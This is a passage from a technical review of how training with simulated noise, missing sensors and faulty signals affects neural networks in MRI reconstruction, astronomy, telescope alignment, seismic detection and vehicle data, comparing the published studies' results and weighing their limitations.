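They trained their main network, SIM, on these examples and about 71,000 real brain slices from fastMRI. They then compared its performance with that of networks trained only on the real slices, on scans from magnets of 0.3 to 7 tesla. They measured image quality in decibels, where a drop of 10 means the average squared error is ten times larger.

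The strongest competing network, E2EVarNet, lost up to 10.0 decibels on unfamiliar datasets, compared with at most 5.6 for SIM. SIM was 1.1 to 4.0 decibels better than the next-best method on every unfamiliar dataset. A version trained only on the simulated scans did almost as well on these datasets, so most of the benefit came from the photographs rather than the real brain slices.

Two radiologists also rated 150 brain scans from 50 people. At an acceleration of 3.2, they judged all of SIM's images good enough for diagnosis and none of E2EVarNet's. At 5.1, they rated 66% to 100% of E2EVarNet's images unusable, depending on the type of scan, compared with 0% to 4% of SIM's. Their ratings differed much more than the decibel scores suggested, because average scores give little weight to a local artefact that could look like disease.

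These gains come only partly from noise training. SIM has a different design from E2EVarNet, which did worse on unfamiliar scans even when both trained on simulated data. Removing either the random coils or the variation in signal strength, which helps set the signal-to-noise ratio, lowered accuracy considerably. The networks trained on real data used only one collection, so the study does not show that simulated scans are better than the varied real scans that Lin and Heckel used.

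Shang and colleagues trained on targets that contain the same noise as the inputs, which Genzel and colleagues call an inverse crime. Using noisy targets improved the scores, but the reference images in the tests were noisy too, so a network could score well by keeping some of the noise. Shang and colleagues did not test SIM against worst-case changes, and it is unclear how stable it would be against them.

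Training on varied photographs did not protect against every change in measurement. Image quality fell markedly on scans that used a pattern of skipped readings the researchers had left out of training. Developers should therefore include in training every pattern that the scanner may use.

Other recent models work on some scanners that were absent from their training. *Enabling Ultra-Fast Cardiovascular Imaging Across Heterogeneous Clinical Environments* (2025) describes a heart-scan model that outperformed its competitors at 0.55 and 5 tesla, two magnet strengths it was not trained on. *SDUM* (2025) reports good results on brain-tumour scans with a new manufacturer and scan type, but calls for more evidence before one model handles all body parts.

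Shang and colleagues made their test inputs by deleting readings from existing scans. This allows an exact comparison with a reference image, but a scanner that actually skips readings may produce different errors, for example because the patient moves at different moments. Shang and colleagues say studies with truly accelerated scans in several hospitals are still needed.

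## Telescopes, seismometers and vehicle data: weak signals and dead sensors

Telescope readings usually come with an estimate of their error, which astronomers can calculate from the number of photons and the detector's known noise. A network can take this estimate as an extra input. Sensors in the ground or in a car pose a further problem, because some can fail while the others keep working.

### Giving the network the size of the error

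In *Noise-Net*, Kang, Klessen and colleagues (2023) studied gas clouds that glow because of the young stars inside them. Their network takes the brightness of 12 spectral lines (narrow bands of colour that the gas emits) and estimates seven properties, such as the cloud's mass and the ages of its star clusters. Clouds with different properties can look alike, so the network returns thousands of possible answers. The most probable value is its best estimate, and their spread gives the uncertainty.

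The training data are 455,174 simulated clouds. Each time the program uses a cloud, it does the following:

1. For each line, draw an error size σ between 0.001% and 31.6% of the line's brightness. The logarithm of σ is uniform, so errors of 0.01% to 0.1% are as common as errors of 1% to 10%.
2. Multiply the exact brightness by 1 + r, where r is a Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ.
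3. Give the network the 12 altered brightness values and the 12 error sizes.
4. Adjust the weights to make the cloud's true properties more probable.

The researchers compared Noise-Net with an ordinary network trained on exact values. That network has no input for the error size, so they varied each observation at random 1,000 to 2,500 times, ran the network on every version and pooled the outputs.

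The ordinary network and Noise-Net were both tested on 100 simulated clouds, with errors in the brightest line from 0.01% to 10%. The ordinary network was more accurate at 0.01%, but for most properties Noise-Net overtook it at an error of about 0.025% to 0.04%. With a 10% error, Noise-Net did about as well as the ordinary network with a 0.4% error.

The table gives the typical factor by which the best estimate was too high or too low when the error was 0.1%.

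| Property | Noise-Net | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud mass | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Share of gas turned into stars | 1.14 | 1.41 |
| Gas density | 1.18 | 1.38 |
| Age of the youngest cluster | 1.12 | 1.45 |
| Age of the oldest cluster | 2.57 | 3.47 |

At 10%, the ordinary network predicted a single, very young cluster in almost every cloud. Its median estimate of the oldest cluster's age was too low by a factor of about 20, compared with about 1.6 for Noise-Net.

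Real errors are usually in the range where Noise-Net is better. In a survey of about 23,000 such clouds, 98% had an error above 0.04% in the brightest line. But the estimates may be less accurate on real readings than in the test. Kang and colleagues describe assigning an error size to each exact brightness, but they don't mention adding a random error of that size. If they didn't add one, both networks were given perfect readings.

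Noise-Net also barely improved once the error fell below 0.1%, although its training included much smaller errors. In the one-weight example, by contrast, a predictor that receives the noise level loses no accuracy on clean readings. Kang and colleagues could not fully explain the difference, but the way the program draws errors may be part of the reason. For one line, the probability of an error below 0.1% is 2/4.5, or 44%. The program draws the errors for the 12 lines separately, so the probability that all are below 0.1% is (2/4.5)¹², or about 1 in 17,000. The network therefore had very few precise observations to learn from.

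A later version draws one error size for the whole observation. In *Spectral classification of young stars using conditional invertible neural networks*, Kang, Itrich and colleagues (2025) found that training failed when they drew a separate error size for each of the 3,433 brightness values in a spectrum, but worked when they used a single size. On simulated stars of 2,600 to 7,000 kelvin, the typical temperature error was 26 kelvin at 0.1% noise, 31 at 1% and 113 at 10%.

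They then applied the network to 2,051 real young stars. Its estimates mostly agreed with those from an older method that matches spectra to well-studied stars, but there were no true values to check them against. The single error size is also a simplification, because for the coolest stars the error at the blue end of the spectrum averaged 13 times the median error.

#### The range of errors in training

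The developer has to choose the range and shape of the errors before training. Noise-Net gave almost the same answers for error sizes above 31.6% as for 31.6%, so it may understate the uncertainty of very poor readings. The ordinary network can use a different error distribution without retraining, but needs more computation for each observation.

A narrower range may be enough when astronomers know the instrument well. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference of Relativistic Mean-Field Couplings for Neutron-Star Equations of State* (2026) describes a network trained with errors of half to twice the expected size. *Flow Matching for Atmospheric Retrieval of Exoplanets* (2024) also makes the noise level an input that astronomers can change when they use the network.

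Some networks also tolerate noise well above the training range. *Map Reconstruction of radio observations with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* (2023) reports training a network with receiver noise, which radio astronomers measure in kelvin, of up to 25 kelvin. When the maximum rose to 160 kelvin in testing, the similarity between the reconstructed and true maps fell only from 0.89 to 0.85.

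#### Separating the two changes

Noise-Net differs from the ordinary network in both its training data and its inputs, so the comparison does not show which change helped more. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images with Spatially Varying Backgrounds*, separated the two changes for a related task, finding stars and galaxies in images with varying blur and background light. They trained one network on images simulated with the conditions of a single patch of sky, and two on images simulated with the conditions of 500 patches. Only one of those two networks also received measurements of each image's blur.

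Both networks with varied training did better than the first on varied images. Most of the gain came from the varied training, since the blur measurements helped to tell faint galaxies from stars but made little difference to finding objects.

On images from the single patch, the network without blur measurements did slightly worse than the specialised network on faint objects in most respects, while the network with them did about as well. The extra input seems to have removed most of the small loss in performance from varied training, as we would expect from the one-weight example.

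Varied training also corrected the first network's overconfidence. On varied images, the first network's 60% ranges for an object's brightness contained the true value only 48% of the time. The ranges from the network with blur measurements contained it about 70% of the time, so they were somewhat too wide.

### How much noise to add when aligning a telescope

If the network does not receive the noise level, the developer has to choose a compromise. *Deep Learning-Based Coarse Alignment and Cophasing of a Distributed-Aperture Telescope* (Arteaga-Marrero, Iborra-Luis and colleagues, 2026) measured that compromise for a telescope whose separate mirrors must work together as one. The paper's network estimates from a single image how far each of four mirrors has moved along its axis (piston) and how much it has tilted in two directions.

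They simulated 10,000 images and trained five networks, adding noise to different shares of the training images at signal-to-noise ratios of 20 to 40 decibels. The table gives the typical errors on noise-free images, averaged over the four mirrors.

| Share augmented with noise | Tilt, first direction (microradians) | Tilt, second direction (microradians) | Piston (micrometres) | Training time (hours) |
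|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.04 | 1.43 | 13.1 | 2.4 |
| 25% | 2.19 | 1.59 | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 2.33 | 1.74 | 14.4 | 13.0 |
| 75% | 2.44 | 1.83 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| 100% | 2.52 | 1.87 | 15.3 | 18.9 |

Full noise training raised the errors on noise-free images by 17% to 30%. The number of training images doubled from the first row to the last, which suggests that the program added noisy copies and kept the originals. If so, half of the images were still clean at a noise share of 100%.

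On noisy images, the best share depended on the noise level. Below 20 decibels, full noise training gave the lowest errors. At 20 decibels, it was still best for tilt, but a 50% share was best for piston. At 40 decibels, a share of about 25% worked best, and above that, the network without noise training was the most accurate.

The choice of network mattered more on noise-free images. Without noise training, EfficientNet-B0 reduced the piston error to 7.3 micrometres, but its accuracy fell faster as noise increased. The aim is to bring the mirrors within a few micrometres, so even this error may be too large.

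Robustness alone can be misleading. Below 20 decibels, the VGG16 network had the lowest errors of the five designs tested. But on noise-free images, its tilt errors were 5.1 and 4.5 microradians and its piston error was 22.3 micrometres, compared with 5.8 microradians and 28.9 micrometres for always guessing zero. A network whose answers hardly depend on the image is already inaccurate without noise, so noise adds little error.

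Arteaga-Marrero and colleagues plan to test the method on the real telescope. All their results so far come from simulated images with Gaussian noise.

### Why a dead sensor differs from a noisy one

A dead sensor gives no information about what it should measure, so a network should ignore it and rely more on the others. The same applies to a lidar beam whose echo from a car never arrives in fog. If every sensor is equally noisy, the network has none to ignore and has to combine all the readings.

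The same training can still help with both problems. Suppose four sensors report the same quantity X, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the training data contain no errors. A predictor that uses only the first sensor is then as accurate as one that averages all four. Their average squared errors differ only when something goes wrong:

| Condition | First sensor only | Average of four sensors |
|---|---|---|
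| No errors | 0 | 0 |
| First sensor stuck at zero | 1 | 0.06 |
| Independent noise of variance 1 in every sensor | 1 | 0.25 |

Sensor dropout is a training method that sets each sensor's readings to zero with probability p. If sensor i has weight wᵢ, the average squared error in this example is

(1 − (1 − p)·Σwᵢ)² + p·(1 − p)·Σwᵢ²

The second term penalises large weights, which favours spreading the weight over several sensors, as noise training does. If we write vᵢ for (1 − p)·wᵢ, the formula becomes

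(1 − Σvᵢ)² + [p/(1 − p)]·Σvᵢ²

This is the error for noise of variance p/(1 − p), or 0.25 when p is 0.2. For this predictor, sensor dropout and noise training differ only in the overall scale of the weights.

A deep network may behave differently because it can treat a reading of exactly zero as a special case. It could therefore learn to handle dead sensors without getting better at handling noisy ones.

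### Missing and random signals in cars

In *Building robust prediction models for defective sensor data using Artificial Neural Networks* (2018), Shekar, de Sá and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on data from the car-parts maker Bosch. Their networks use 149 signals to assign a car's fuel system one of seven condition grades. They trained one group of networks on records with between 20 and 140 signals set to zero, and another on records with the same numbers of signals replaced by random values. They call the replaced signals noisy, but the random values were unrelated to the true ones, so they simulate a faulty sensor rather than ordinary sensor noise.

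An ordinary network's accuracy fell to about 50% with 140 signals missing, little better than the 47% from always choosing the most common grade. A network trained with 80 missing signals still reached about 85% with 100 missing.

Training with missing signals gave only limited protection against random values. Accuracy fell much sooner than when signals were missing, although networks trained with 80 or 100 missing signals still did better than the ordinary network. Training on random values worked better. A network trained with 80 random signals reached 88% accuracy when 40 signals were random.

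Networks trained on random values also remained accurate when signals were missing, and they did better than the ordinary network under strong added noise. Shekar and colleagues suggest that this is because the random values include zeros.

The missing signals may also have been an easier test. The researchers rescaled every signal to mean 0 and variance 1, and probably set the missing signals to zero after this step. If so, each dead sensor's reading was replaced by its average value, which gives an average squared error of 1, compared with 2 for a random value of variance 1. A real sensor stuck at zero volts could give a reading far outside its normal range and do more harm.

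Noise training can also help when software fills in missing readings. Nakamura and Fukagata (2021), in *Robust training approach of neural networks for fluid flow state estimations*, used sensors on a wall to estimate the flow of a simulated fluid near it, and filled gaps by interpolating between neighbouring sensors. They trained one network on an equal mix of clean and noisy data, with a noise variance of 10% of the signal's. With half the sensors missing, this network had a lower error than a network trained only on clean data had with no sensors missing.

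Interpolation makes a missing sensor look more like a noisy one, because the filled-in value is often roughly right. Training with noise may also have reduced overfitting, which would explain why it helped so much.

### Sensor dropout and weak signals

Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, found that sensor dropout can also protect against added noise, but only in some networks. The task was to decide whether a short recording contains an event. The 28,462 recordings, each reduced to eight channels, came from Japanese seismometers, an optical fibre in a borehole in Utah and vibration sensors on machinery. During training, Kurosawa set each channel to zero with a probability of 20% but always kept at least one, so about one recording in six remained complete.

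The main network, CEPHALON, has eight parallel branches and three interchangeable outputs. The table compares two versions of it that differ only in whether training used sensor dropout. The score is the probability that the network ranks a random recording with an event above a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Test condition | With sensor dropout | Without sensor dropout |
|---|---|---|
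| No errors | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Four of eight channels missing | 0.982 | 0.741 |
| Seven of eight channels missing | 0.586 | 0.543 |
| Added noise, 0 decibels | 0.970 | 0.808 |
| Added noise, −5 decibels | 0.899 | 0.603 |

Sensor dropout greatly improved CEPHALON's accuracy in noise, although training included no added noise. The network's extra branches and outputs mattered less, since it still scored 0.853 at −5 decibels with only one of each switched on.

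However, not every network showed this benefit. The next table gives the scores of four designs, all trained with the same sensor dropout.

| Network | Four channels missing | Seven channels missing | Noise, −2.5 decibels | Noise, −5 decibels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.939 | 0.899 |
| Convolutional network | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.572 | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.532 | 0.502 |
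| Small transformer | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.805 | 0.698 |

The two convolutional networks handled missing channels at least as well as CEPHALON but performed close to chance in noise. Kurosawa attributes CEPHALON's tolerance of noise mainly to sensor dropout, but the other networks had the same training, so the tolerance must depend on the combination of training and design. The test of spare parts does not show which part of the design matters, because all the branches were available during training.

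This is compatible with the Bosch results, where training on missing signals gave some protection against random signals, but much less than training on random values did. Kurosawa did not train any network on added noise, so it is unclear whether ordinary noise training would have worked better or rescued the convolutional networks.

The noise test may also have been easier than real monitoring. Kurosawa scaled the noise to the power of each recording, so louder recordings received more noise. Suppose a recording with an event has a power of 4 and a quiet one has a power of 1. At −10 decibels, they receive noise with powers of 40 and 10, giving totals of 44 and 11, so the recording with the event is still four times as powerful. In the field, both might have background noise with a power of 40, giving totals of 44 and 41.

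Loudness was the main clue to events in the borehole recordings. This could explain why CEPHALON still scored 0.907 on them at −10 decibels, although that test had only 150 recordings. Tests with recorded background noise would be more convincing, and Kurosawa calls them the most important next step.

For missing sensors, the benefit of dropout is better established. *MAESTRO* (2025) describes a network for recordings from many types of sensor. With 40% of the sensors missing, it reports a score of 0.71 when the network was trained with simulated sensor loss and 0.62 when it was trained without. With all sensors present, the scores were 0.78 and 0.76, respectively.

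### When training and testing use the same kinds of error

A network may not learn to handle an error even if its training data include it. In *Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder*, Shrestha and Papadopoulos (2026) trained three networks to identify whether a person, Openpilot, Tesla Autopilot or Cadillac Super Cruise is driving a car. The networks use 32 consecutive readings of 11 signals, such as speed, steering angle and whether the brake lights are on.

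The researchers simulated five families of errors. During training, they corrupted 85% of the batches of examples, each with one family at severity 1 to 3. They tested the networks on the same families at severity 1 to 5. The table gives the transformer's macro-F1. The other two networks had similar results.

| Error | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise and slow drift | 0.865 | 0.820 |
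| Related signals disturbed together | 0.800 | 0.784 |
| Signals shifted in time | 0.527 | 0.461 |
| On-off signals frozen or flipped | 0.904 | 0.870 |
| Contradictory on-off signals | 0.914 | 0.912 |

For most families, scores declined only slightly at severities 4 and 5, which were absent from training. Scores on clean data also changed little across the three networks, from 0.90 to 0.93 after clean training to 0.904 to 0.916 after training on corrupted data.

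Time shifts were the exception. Even the mildest shift reduced the scores to about 0.5, although training had included such shifts. The networks may depend on the exact timing between signals, such as how soon the car accelerates after the pedal moves. Shifts may destroy that information, in which case training cannot restore it, or the networks may have had too few shifted examples to learn how to use it.

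The recordings came from separate Comma, Cadillac and Tesla collections, so the networks may also have partly learned to recognise the car or its recording equipment. Time shifts could have disrupted the patterns they used to do this too.

The study does not report how the networks trained on clean data performed on corrupted data, so it is unclear how much training on corrupted data helped. It also did not leave any family of faults out of training, so it cannot show whether the benefit extends to an unfamiliar fault.

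Shrestha and Papadopoulos propose both aligning the signals before they reach the network and training more on time shifts. Alignment is probably the better first step when the recordings have reliable timestamps, because software can then correct a constant delay directly.
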